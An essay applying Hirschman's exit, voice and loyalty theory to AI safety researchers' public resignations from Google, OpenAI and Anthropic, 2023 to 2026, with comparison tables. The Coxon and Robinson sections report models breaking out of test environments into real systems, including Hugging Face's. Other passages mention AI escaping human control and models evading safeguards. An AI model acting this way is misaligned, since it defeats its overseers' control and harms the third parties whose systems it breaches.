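# Public resignations by AI safety researchers as exit and voice

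## Exit, voice and loyalty in Hirschman's theory

Since 2023, several researchers leaving Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly criticised their employer or the whole AI industry. One of them, Jan Leike, co-led an OpenAI team that worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. He resigned in May 2024 and within days wrote on social media that safety had taken second place to products. Before the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, a competitor.

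Scholars call leaving an organisation while publicly criticising it a public resignation, or noisy exit, and leaving without public criticism a silent exit. Both raise the old question of whether a member who objects to what an organisation does will achieve more by leaving or by staying to argue. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who published *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* in 1970.

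The employers here are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models. Many of their own staff think the technology could end in catastrophe. Engineers train a model on vast amounts of text and on feedback instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably tell from the trained model how it will behave in a new situation. Some researchers fear that a system more capable than people, with aims its makers never intended, would escape their control; others worry more about what malicious users could do with it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They kept competing to build the technology afterwards, and an employee who thinks they are moving too fast has to decide what to do.

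### Leaving and complaining

Hirschman's theory starts with an organisation in decline, such as a firm whose product gets worse or a union whose leaders stop doing their job. Customers or members who notice can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change the organisation by complaint, argument or protest, which he called voice. Voice can come from inside or outside the organisation. Loyalty is an attachment that makes a member slower to leave and, in Hirschman's account, more willing to speak up.

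Economists had studied exit and neglected voice. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* recounts the book's best-known criticism of the profession, aimed at Milton Friedman's proposal that parents express their views about schools by moving their children from one to another. Hirschman remarked that someone with less training in economics might think the direct way to express a view was to express it.

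The two responses also carry different amounts of information. A manager learns from falling sales that something is wrong, but can learn from a complaint what it is. Hirschman (1980), in a follow-up essay also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and first published in 1974, gave the example of day care for small children. Parents wanted the service before anyone knew how to provide it well, so detailed criticism was more useful to providers than the loss of customers. He thought voice was the better response wherever buyers and sellers were equally unsure what a good product would look like. AI safety closely fits this description, because nobody has a settled method for making a very capable model safe. An alarmed researcher who leaves silently deprives the company of the criticism it most needs.

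Hirschman's theory grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways. They competed with lorries to carry groundnuts to the coast but did not improve, contrary to what textbook economics predicted. The shippers whom bad service hurt most, and who would have complained most, had switched to lorries, while public money covered the railways' losses. Hirschman saw the same pattern in schools. The parents who care most about teaching are the first to move their children to private schools, so the public school loses the people best able to say what has gone wrong, and officials may even welcome the drop in complaints.

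Dowding and John, in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, separated two mechanisms in this argument. Easy exit may leave citizens out of practice at complaining, or it may remove the alert ones and leave the inert behind. They then looked for the trade-off between exit and voice in an online survey about British public services. Dissatisfied people complained more. More alert users were likelier to move from public to private provision, and people with no outside option were likelier to complain than people who had one. Dowding and John claimed only some evidence that the trade-off might exist, and dissatisfaction was only weakly linked to moving to another area. Because the survey was carried out only once, it could not show whether people left because earlier complaints had failed.

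Applied to an AI company, the claim is that the researchers most worried about catastrophe will quit first, leaving fewer people to support the next objection. A survey about schools and street lighting lends this hypothesis only modest support.

### Why the possibility of leaving matters

In Hirschman's theory, the possibility of exit strengthens voice, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. Actually leaving uses up that voice, so members are in the strongest position when they can leave but haven't yet. For this reason, Hirschman did not conclude that organisations should lock their members in.

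Later theorists who turned the framework into formal games went further and concluded that voice has no power without a credible exit. Schoppa thinks they lost half of Hirschman's insight. Organising is hard because each person would rather let others do the work, but people who can't escape a problem have the strongest reason to organise against it. One of his illustrations is a dictator considering whether it is safe to multiply water charges by five. Households cannot switch water suppliers, which is much of the reason a sudden rise could bring them onto the streets. On this view, leaders listen both when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, and voice is weakest between those extremes.

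Hirschman had made a similar point about political parties. The Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater in 1964, and the Democrats nominated George McGovern in 1972. Both were candidates of their party's most committed wing, even though, under simple voting theory, party leaders can ignore that wing because it has nowhere else to go.

AI researchers can leave their jobs relatively easily, at least as far as finding work goes, because rivals want them badly. Both accounts predict that management will listen to such people, but in the formal models this holds only if the organisation needs the particular person who threatens to go. A leading scientist may meet that condition where a junior member of a policy team does not.

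Loyalty is the least precise part of Hirschman's theory. His loyal members stay longer than a less attached person would because they hope to put things right, and while they stay they have a reason to speak. The political theorist Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, criticised the book's internal logic, and Schoppa quotes his verdict that loyalty was an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could invoke to explain almost any outcome. The criticism has some merit, since loyalty can explain both why a worried researcher stays and why the researcher then complains. Dowding and John made the idea more testable by looking for observable ties, such as family and friends in a neighbourhood, and predicting that people who have them will move less and speak up more. At an AI company, the equivalent ties would be to colleagues or to a founding mission that staff joined to serve.

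### Harms that follow the leaver

Hirschman's theory treats public goods and public bads differently, because they affect everyone whether or not they belong to the organisation that produces them. Parents who take a child out of a bad public school still live among people the school educates badly. Hirschman argued that full exit from such harms is impossible, and that the real choice is between speaking from inside the organisation and speaking from outside, as people do when they resign under protest.

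This part of the theory fits AI best. Leike no longer works at OpenAI, but if the company lost control of a dangerous system, he would live with the consequences like everyone else. The same is true of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Quitting solves the problem for someone who leaves over bad pay, but someone who leaves over the risk of catastrophe has not solved anything yet, which helps explain why so many of these researchers keep speaking out after they leave.

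Speaking out can also be rewarding when the harm is public. Hirschman admitted that his book had treated voice too simply as a burden. He wrote that customers leave when a product tastes worse but protest when it endangers health, and that for people who care about a public cause, taking part in the campaign can be the next best thing to winning it. A public resignation may therefore bring the researcher some satisfaction as well as sacrifice.

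The risk of public harm is also the best argument for staying. If an organisation can do enormous damage, it matters that someone sensible is present when it makes decisions. Hirschman, who had nuclear-armed states in mind, granted that some "spinelessness" among enlightened officials might be socially useful for this reason, but he thought the world was more likely to suffer from too much of it than too little. The argument for staying grows stronger as the organisation gets worse, so an official who accepts it may never decide to leave.

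Hirschman's evidence came from the Vietnam War, when several senior members of Lyndon Johnson's administration opposed escalation but did not resign in public protest. He drew on an essay by James Thomson, a former official who had witnessed this. The best-known doubter was George Ball, the under secretary of state, who argued against the war in meeting after meeting and left quietly in 1966. His colleagues came to treat him as the house dissenter. They heard him out and could feel that they had considered the other side, while he could feel that he had done his duty. Because they knew in advance what he would say, they could discount it. Hirschman argued that such a dissenter keeps his place by giving up his strongest means of influence, the threat to resign and say why.

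Hirschman also thought officials overrated their influence. In a government as powerful as Washington's, even a slight effect on policy looks worth almost any compromise. An AI researcher who believes that the next few models may decide humanity's future could reason the same way and be right. The Vietnam case shows how dissent can become routine, but not what a resignation in public protest would have achieved in 1965, because nobody at that level tried one. Hirschman regretted how rare such exits were in American government. In the 1974 essay he placed his hopes in a study by Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband, who were compiling resignations from high office in the United States and Britain since 1900 to see whether the leavers gave reasons and what happened to them afterwards.

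### Two choices instead of one

Much of Hirschman's book reads as if an unhappy member must choose between exit and voice. Schoppa reports Barry's objection that the member makes two decisions: whether to leave or stay, and whether to speak or keep silent. A member can combine these in any way. Hirschman later took a similar view, and his dictionary entry *Exit and voice* (2008) describes the two as "not mutually exclusive". He also wrote a 1993 essay on East Germany, where mass departures helped set off the protests of 1989.

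Dowding, John and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed three decades of research and found the results disappointing. They blamed the apparent simplicity of Hirschman's scheme, and argued that researchers must separate different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty before they can test the theory. People have more reason to leave when their complaints have failed than when they have worked, so a resignation often comes late in an internal dispute. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership for quite some time before he quit.

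Barry's two decisions give four positions. The table counts only public speech as speaking, since outsiders rarely learn what an employee said in meetings.

| | Criticises in public | Makes no public criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and criticised its priorities | The founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI around the start of 2021 without attacking it at the time |
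| Stays | Four serving OpenAI employees, who signed a June 2024 open letter, anonymously, calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks | Members of Leike's team who took other work at OpenAI after the company dissolved the team, and published no complaint |

The bottom right-hand cell is the hardest to fill accurately. Silence looks the same whether a person is content, frightened, or working privately to change the company's position, and nothing public shows which of Leike's former colleagues shared his view. Leaving is therefore hard to compare with staying, because the record includes many people who left and spoke but almost nothing about people who stayed and quietly got their way.

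### Exit to a rival

Anthropic's founders exited OpenAI to start a competitor. Hirschman's customers can also switch to a competitor, but his Vietnam officials could not. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research. At the end of 2020 the company announced his departure in friendly terms and said that he and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. His sister Daniela Amodei and several senior researchers also left, and in 2021 the group launched Anthropic as a company devoted to building AI safely. Dario Amodei later argued for exit over voice, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

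Events at OpenAI bore out part of the theory. The company lost a group that included many of the people who cared most about safety, along with whatever they would have said in its later disputes. In an ordinary market, exit might still correct the problem, since customers and workers move to the better firm and the worse one has to reform. But Hirschman also described markets in which several suppliers are equally unsatisfactory and unhappy customers circle among them. Each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so none learns that it needs to improve. Something like this can happen when researchers move from one frontier company to the next. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and others have since left Anthropic with public criticism of their own.

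A rival company can also add to the public harm. Anthropic's defenders say that a careful company among the leaders sets a standard that the others feel pressure to match. Its critics reply that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Hirschman's theory does not settle the dispute, because the shippers in his railway example did not start a competing railway. It does show that the founders could not escape the risk they worried about by leaving, and that the value of their exit depends on how Anthropic behaves.

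### Where employees are not customers

Hirschman designed his theory for customers and members of organisations, and it fits employees badly in several places. He assumed that customers lose nothing by leaving, while complaining takes effort. He later conceded that leaving can be expensive even for someone who feels no loyalty, as when a firm has spent years training a specialised supplier. Employees normally face losses when they leave, which can include income, shares and daily contact with the people who know the work best.

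Employers also have authority over their employees, whereas a shop has none over the customer it wants back. A manager can pass over an employee who complains and may take the complaint itself as disloyalty, so an employee who feels loyal may well say nothing, the reverse of what Hirschman expected. Workplace scholars have added another response, neglect, for people who stay but put in less effort. *All powerful voice?* argues that power underlies exit, loyalty and neglect as much as voice, and that studies of speaking up at work should therefore cover all four.

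When enough customers leave a firm, the lost revenue forces it to change or close, but a company can often replace a departing researcher, perhaps with somebody less troubled by the work. Hirschman's customer is also unhappy with what she receives, while the researcher may be very well paid and treated and object to what the company might do to everyone else. The nearest parallel in Hirschman's writing is the shareholder. He described American universities in the early 1970s that held stock in companies they thought were polluting or discriminating, and that mostly chose to vote and argue instead of selling. Some of their advisers held that an ethical investor should sell only after argument had failed.

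Shareholders and customers know roughly what the press has reported, but an AI safety researcher has seen the tests and sat in the meetings, and has usually signed an agreement to keep them confidential. A researcher who resigns and speaks publicly therefore knows far more than the public does, but may be free to tell only part of it.

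## What researchers said when they left, 2023 to 2026

Most people who have publicly resigned from frontier AI companies have revealed little that was secret. They have described priorities, pressures and private fears, and only a few have reported an event that others could check. Some blame their own managers, while others blame a race that they say no single company can stop.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

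On 1 May 2023, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, 75, had quit Google after about ten years there. He had helped create the AI industry through his work on neural networks, the loosely brain-inspired programs behind modern AI, but was not a safety researcher. He told the newspaper that a part of him now regretted that work.

When a reporter implied that Hinton had left Google in order to criticise it, Hinton replied on Twitter the same day that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He added that "Google has acted very responsibly". He told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about the company, and that they would be more credible if he no longer worked there. He also gave his age as a reason, telling MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering a lot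 of details.

Hinton blamed competition, saying that Google had held back its technology for fear of causing harm until Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and threatened Google's main business. He expected the first dangers to be lost jobs and a flood of fakes that would leave people unable to "know what is true anymore", a phrase CNN quoted again in 2026. Later, he thought, machines smarter than people might escape human control. He had once believed such machines were thirty to fifty years away, but no longer did.

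Hinton's reasons for changing his mind were scientific. A large language model has far fewer connections than a human brain but knows far more than any one person, so he suspected that its way of learning might be better than ours. Thousands of copies of a model can also learn from different material and pool the results at once, which people cannot do. Hinton reported no events inside Google, so anyone could weigh these arguments without taking his word for what happened there.

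He was less sure of the remedy. He wanted leading scientists to work together on controlling AI, and thought companies should not scale it up further until they understood whether they could control it. But he doubted that governments could enforce a limit, since a company or country can develop AI in secret more easily than nuclear weapons.

Hinton did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Hirschman argued that members normally give up their voice when they leave, but Hinton could speak more freely after leaving because he had treated his job as a reason to keep quiet in public. He kept his emeritus post at the University of Toronto, has campaigned on AI risk since leaving Google, and shared the 2024 Nobel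 Prize in Physics.

### Two farewells from one OpenAI team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving the company.

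When he left, Sutskever praised OpenAI and said he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across most intellectual work). *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported this alongside Leike's very different message. Sutskever made no criticisms or demands, and about his plans he said only that his next project mattered to him personally. The next month he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that promised to build one product and protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. A reader could take that promise as a comment on OpenAI, but *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) noted that he had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety eight months after leaving.

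Ilya Sutskever had been much less content than his farewell post suggested. In November 2023 he joined the other directors who briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, then said he regretted it. In sworn testimony that became public in 2025, he said he had earlier written a long memo to the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. A warm farewell is therefore poor evidence that a researcher had no complaints.

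Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." He explained why in a thread on 17 May. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research, but his dispute with its leaders over the company's core priorities had "reached a breaking point". His best-known line was that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike's thread listed work he thought deserved much more of the company's attention, including security, monitoring, resistance to attack and the effects of AI on society. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had made a public promise about computing power, so journalists could follow up on this complaint. His other criticisms were his own judgement. He did not name a manager or describe a dangerous model or a broken rule.

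Leike proposed changes only within OpenAI, which he wrote must become a "safety-first AGI company". He did not call for a law, a pause or an outside inspector. He addressed his last lines to the colleagues he was leaving, asking them to act with a seriousness that matched what they were building. He told them that he was counting on them and that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

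Leike's resignation was unusual because he used it both to criticise OpenAI's leaders and to encourage voice among the people who stayed, as if to make up for the loss that Hirschman expected when alert members leave. His appeal to staff to reform the company soon became awkward, because he moved to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

### Criticism that grew after the exit

William Saunders, who worked on the superalignment team, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there, without a public protest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April. He wrote on an online forum that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

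Kokotajlo had tried voice before he resigned. He told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more effort on controlling AI, and that Altman had agreed but little had changed. He also said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' shared safety board. Microsoft first disputed this and later confirmed it.

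Saunders became more outspoken as the year went on, and by the summer he was comparing OpenAI to the builders of the Titanic. In September 2024 he told a United States Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that the company could make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He described long periods when weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, get past its access controls and steal its most advanced models.

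Kokotajlo's and Saunders's accounts come closest to whistleblowing, which means disclosing a specific wrong or danger to someone who can act on it. Neither man gave his full account on the day he left. Both signed the June 2024 open letter on the right to warn, so their first shared demand was for freedom to speak. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI may develop. Saunders kept speaking about the risks and did not join another frontier company.

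### The ambiguous departures of late 2024

Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness and had worked there for more than six years. In October 2024, Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported that he had resigned and that OpenAI was disbanding his team. Brundage wrote in a farewell essay that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either.

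He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, which makes the statement less of an accusation than it first appears. His stated reasons for leaving were mostly about his own work. He wanted to publish freely, be less biased and work on problems that affected the whole industry. He later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, having come to think that they could not be left to check their own safety.

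Richard Ngo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in November. He wrote that he still had unanswered questions about the events of the previous year, which made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He thought the company was well on track to build AGI, but that helping to make the result go well was much harder than he had realised. He gave no examples and made no requests of the company. He continued his research independently.

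Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left at the end of the same month. She told colleagues that she was unsettled by changes over the past year and the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She thought she could now do more from outside. Like Leike, she advised her colleagues not to assume that OpenAI's current approach to safety would be enough for much more powerful systems. She later joined Eleos AI Research, a group that studies whether AI systems themselves could deserve moral concern.

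Steven Adler had also left by the end of 2024 but announced it only in January 2025. He had spent four years at OpenAI and led safety work on its product launches. He said he would miss many parts of the job and that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". Nolan quoted him asking whether humanity would survive long enough for him to need retirement savings.

Adler wrote that no company knows how to align AI, or keep it to human goals and values, and that the faster companies race, the less likely anyone is to find out in time. He called the result a bad equilibrium, in which even a company that wants to be careful faces rivals that cut corners to catch up, so they all speed up. By this argument, replacing OpenAI's leaders with more cautious ones would not be enough, and Adler therefore hoped the companies would say openly which safety regulations could stop the race. He has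 since written about AI policy as an independent author and has criticized OpenAI much more directly.

### Two resignations in one week

On Monday 9 February 2026, two people left two companies. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic and posted his letter to colleagues online. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises that included AI but went well beyond it. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and he described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

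It is unclear whom Sharma was accusing. He did not identify a decision, product or incident at Anthropic, or propose a change the company could make. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that he planned to study poetry and become "invisible". The letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt he was compromising his values, but it does not give readers enough information to judge whether Anthropic had done anything wrong.

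Zoë Hitzig, an economist and published poet, spent two years helping OpenAI decide how to build and price its models. Edwards reported in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (2026) that she resigned over advertisements in ChatGPT on the day the company began testing them, and explained why in a New York Times essay two days later.

Hitzig wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that OpenAI now held an "archive of human candor". She did not argue that advertising is always wrong, and she expected the first version of the ads to follow OpenAI's promises to label them and keep them from influencing answers. But she thought the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She compared this with Facebook,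 which had weakened its early privacy promises under the same kind of pressure.

Hitzig's evidence was a public business decision and an economist's argument about incentives. Her remedies were more detailed than those of the other departing researchers. Companies that profit from AI could subsidise people who cannot pay for it, an independent body with real power could govern the use of personal data, or a trust could hold the data on users' behalf. Her essay reached beyond people who fear an AI catastrophe, because a reader who thinks human extinction is far-fetched can still object to advertising based on what users disclose about their health. She also held a junior fellowship at Harvard, so she had a post outside the industry.

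### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in a thread of seven posts. He gave up shares that were two months from vesting, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026).

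"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds people and builds its own successors. He claimed that such systems could soon hack anything, transform any field overnight, and gain real power and resources, and he cited recent progress in each area as evidence.

Coxon then wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the claim that depended most on his experience as an insider. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers, whom he did not name, softened their language in the press and then expressed fear to him in private. Outsiders could not check these conversations from the thread alone, but two researchers still at Anthropic soon agreed in public with parts of what he said.

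Coxon also tried to explain why people with this belief would carry on. Many at OpenAI, he wrote, had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they believed they had to get there first despite the risk. His account of Anthropic challenges the reasoning behind its founding, because it implies that confidence in one's own carefulness helps keep the race going.

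Press reports changed the wording of these statements in ways that affected their meaning. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) dropped the word "many" from the remark about OpenAI's staff, which made the charge broader. Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), reported a warning that "some" developers feared for human life, whereas Coxon had written about the people building AI in general.

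Part of his case was about who has the right to decide. He called it a "hubristic gamble" to accept the race and begin its final stage from "a private company's Slack", its internal messaging service. He thought that rushing to solve alignment under such pressure would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better option. Someone could share Anthropic's low opinion of its rivals and still agree with him, since distrusting them does not give the company the public's permission to take the risk.

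Anthropic's defenders can answer that if a careful company stops while the others continue, the public faces the same danger with fewer careful people at the front of the field. Coxon replied that the companies could coordinate. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, and he thought they had become more workable after the "Hugging Face attack". During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that models had broken out of their test environments and got into real computer systems. One of the targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

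Coxon was less hopeful about the rest of the world. He did not think events were on track to prevent a global race, and thought preventing one might take costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. His disagreement with his former employer is therefore largely about whether rivals, including those in China, would keep to a limit. He did not explain how governments would check for cheating, the problem that had troubled Hinton in 2023.

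In the last post, Coxon addressed researchers at all the companies. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He also asked whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, or use the moment to call for different conditions. Although he had left, he urged those who remained to use their voice and did not ask them to resign. He announced no new job.

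### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had quit. He had spent three and a half years at the company and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), wrote the safety reports for twelve launches. In these reports, a company explains how it tested a new model and what dangers it found.

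Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and then improves the safeguards. He called this trial and error and granted that the company had thrived on it. But in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He wrote that those failures grow in scale as systems become more capable.

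Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. But he complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and that people working at that pace cannot take the care he thought necessary. He called the culture broken for this reason. A new rule would not fix it if the staff who had to follow the rule never had enough time.

His main evidence, the breach of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, was already public. The event fits his theory well, because trial and error had produced a failure that affected another company. His authority came from the safety reports. Over successive launches, he had seen how much OpenAI knew about a model when it decided to release it, although the passages the press quoted do not describe any launch in detail.

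Robinson proposed that AI companies learn from nuclear power plants. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarised this as layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake cannot lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," Robinson wrote. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) presented the proposal as a call for regulation, but the lines that both articles quote describe how companies should work, and a company could adopt much of this without waiting for a law.

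The comparison is limited because engineers who design backup systems for a reactor understand the physics and can list most of the ways it might fail, while nobody has a similar list for a very capable model. A model that looks for ways around a safeguard is also a different problem from a pump that breaks. Nuclear operators also learned some of their habits from accidents. But Robinson's narrower point still holds. Independent checks and enough time to plan are useful when engineers understand a system badly, perhaps more so than when they understand it well.

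OpenAI could also point out that, as Constantin reports, it shelved the launch of a new model that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is evidence against the idea that the company always puts its launch schedule ahead of safety. But Robinson's warning was about failures that tests miss, so catching one failure does not refute it. In a radio interview a week later, he repeated the charge that the culture was broken.

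### The statements side by side

The dates below show when each researcher left, but Adler and Saunders voiced their criticism later. "Blames" means the target of the researcher's main complaint.

| Who | Role | Blames | Main claim | Evidence disclosed | Remedy | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Neural-network pioneer, Google | Competition | Machines may soon outthink people and escape control | Public scientific argument | Joint research on control before further scaling | Emeritus professor and campaigner |
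| William Saunders, Feb 2024 | Superalignment researcher, OpenAI | OpenAI | It cannot decide responsibly alone | Weak security around its models | Freedom to warn, outside oversight | Senate testimony |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, Apr 2024 | Governance researcher, OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders | They will not act responsibly near AGI | A test that skipped a safety board | Freedom to warn the public | AI Futures Project |
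| Ilya Sutskever, May 2024 | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI will build safe AGI | None | None | Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Superalignment co-lead, OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders | Products come before safety | His team's struggle for computing power | A safety-first OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, Oct 2024 | Senior adviser, OpenAI | Nobody in particular | No company is ready for AGI, nor is the world | His general judgement | Independent research and policy work | AI auditing institute |
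| Richard Ngo, Nov 2024 | Governance researcher, OpenAI | OpenAI, mildly | He found it harder to trust that his work did good | None | None | Independent research |
| Rosie Campbell, Nov 2024 | Policy researcher, OpenAI | OpenAI, mildly | Present safety methods may not be enough | Loss of colleagues and her team | Colleagues should keep to the mission | Eleos AI Research |
| Steven Adler, late 2024 | Product safety lead, OpenAI | The race | Nobody can align AGI, and racing makes a solution less likely | His general judgement | Candour about the regulation needed | Independent writing |
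| Mrinank Sharma, Feb 2026 | Safeguards Research lead, Anthropic | Unclear | The world is in peril, and values give way to pressure | None | None for the company | Poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, Feb 2026 | Economist, OpenAI | OpenAI's business model | Advertising will erode its promises to users | Public advertising plan | Subsidies, or independent control of data | Harvard fellowship |
| Jacob Coxon, Sept 2026 | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI and the race | They are gambling with everyone's lives | Fears expressed in private, public incidents | Pacing agreements, perhaps a temporary ban | None announced |
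| David Robinson, Oct 2026 | Transparency lead, OpenAI | OpenAI's culture | Trial and error guarantees growing failures | Public incidents | Nuclear-style planning and backup | None announced |

### What kind of voice came with the exit

Of the thirteen, Sutskever came closest to leaving silently. His public statement praised the company, which gave it no reason to change, and he criticized it only in the boardroom. Hinton and Adler combined exit with voice directed at the industry, though Adler later criticized OpenAI as well. Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Hitzig and Robinson directed theirs at their employers. Coxon directed his at both, because he thought the two companies had chosen to accept a race that each could help stop.

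The remedies that departing researchers propose depend largely on what they blame. Those who blame management mostly want it to behave differently, while those who think companies are trapped in a race want measures that bind every company, since one that reforms alone may fall behind. This matters for Hirschman's theory because a manager who agrees that the race is dangerous, but believes the company cannot leave it, may understand the complaint and still change nothing.

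Some of the researchers who left don't fit neatly into any one category. Brundage criticised everybody's readiness in terms that he expected his own bosses to accept. Ngo expressed distrust but made no accusation, and Sharma did not say who had caused the distress he expressed. Leike, Campbell and Coxon all spoke partly to people who were staying. They had given up their own voice inside the company and were trying to strengthen the voice of those who remained, which Hirschman's image of a customer walking out of a shop hardly allows for.

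Many of the farewells expressed loyalty. Leike wrote that he loved his team, and Robinson defended his former colleagues. This fits Hirschman's account of loyalty. But Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, was obviously attached to it and praised it in public, so loyalty could equally explain his silence. This supports Barry's criticism of the concept.

### How many people left in protest

Early in 2025, people who work on AI safety argued over whether there had been a wave of protest resignations, as journalists often write. A researcher who had talked to many of the leavers said most had gone partly because they thought their company too careless, but he would not usually describe them as leaving "in protest". Most had not directly criticised the company afterwards. In his experience, they had found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere.

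Another participant said one or two people had quit specifically to protest against safety policies, and that none of them had seen staying as a workable option. A third replied that around six people had denounced OpenAI's attitude to risk when announcing their departure, in terms that were strong by professional standards, and that they had certainly used their departures to protest, whatever their reasons for leaving.

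Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things. The low estimate counts people who resigned because of unsafe policies, while the higher one counts people who criticised the company as they left, so both could be correct about the same group. Hinton's case shows how much motives and actions can differ. He left partly because of his age and had no protest to make against Google, but he used his freedom to warn the world about AI.

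Even when researchers explain their departures in full, their motives may remain unclear. The participants in the discussion could not agree on whether Brundage and Ngo had resigned over safety, and one thought the connection to safety became clear only from what Brundage wrote afterwards. A former OpenAI researcher among them said that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant factor in leaving but that its safety policies had not, though others might call both safety concerns. Another participant suggested that someone who has struggled in the job has a reason to claim they left on principle.

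Only a small share of departures came with public criticism. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who, in addition to Leike and Sutskever, had recently left the group at OpenAI that worked on the dangers of AGI. Kokotajlo, the source of the story, estimated that nearly half the group had left. None of the eight is known for publicly attacking the company when they left. One of them, the co-founder John Schulman, said that he was moving to Anthropic to focus on alignment, and that a lack of support at OpenAI was not the reason.

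Two of the eight later spoke out. In April 2025 Jeffrey Wu and Todor Markov were among twelve former employees who asked a court to let them support Elon Musk's case against OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure. Others may have had no complaint, or may have been afraid to make one. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could put departing employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company, so a quiet departure before then is even weaker evidence of what someone thought than a later one.

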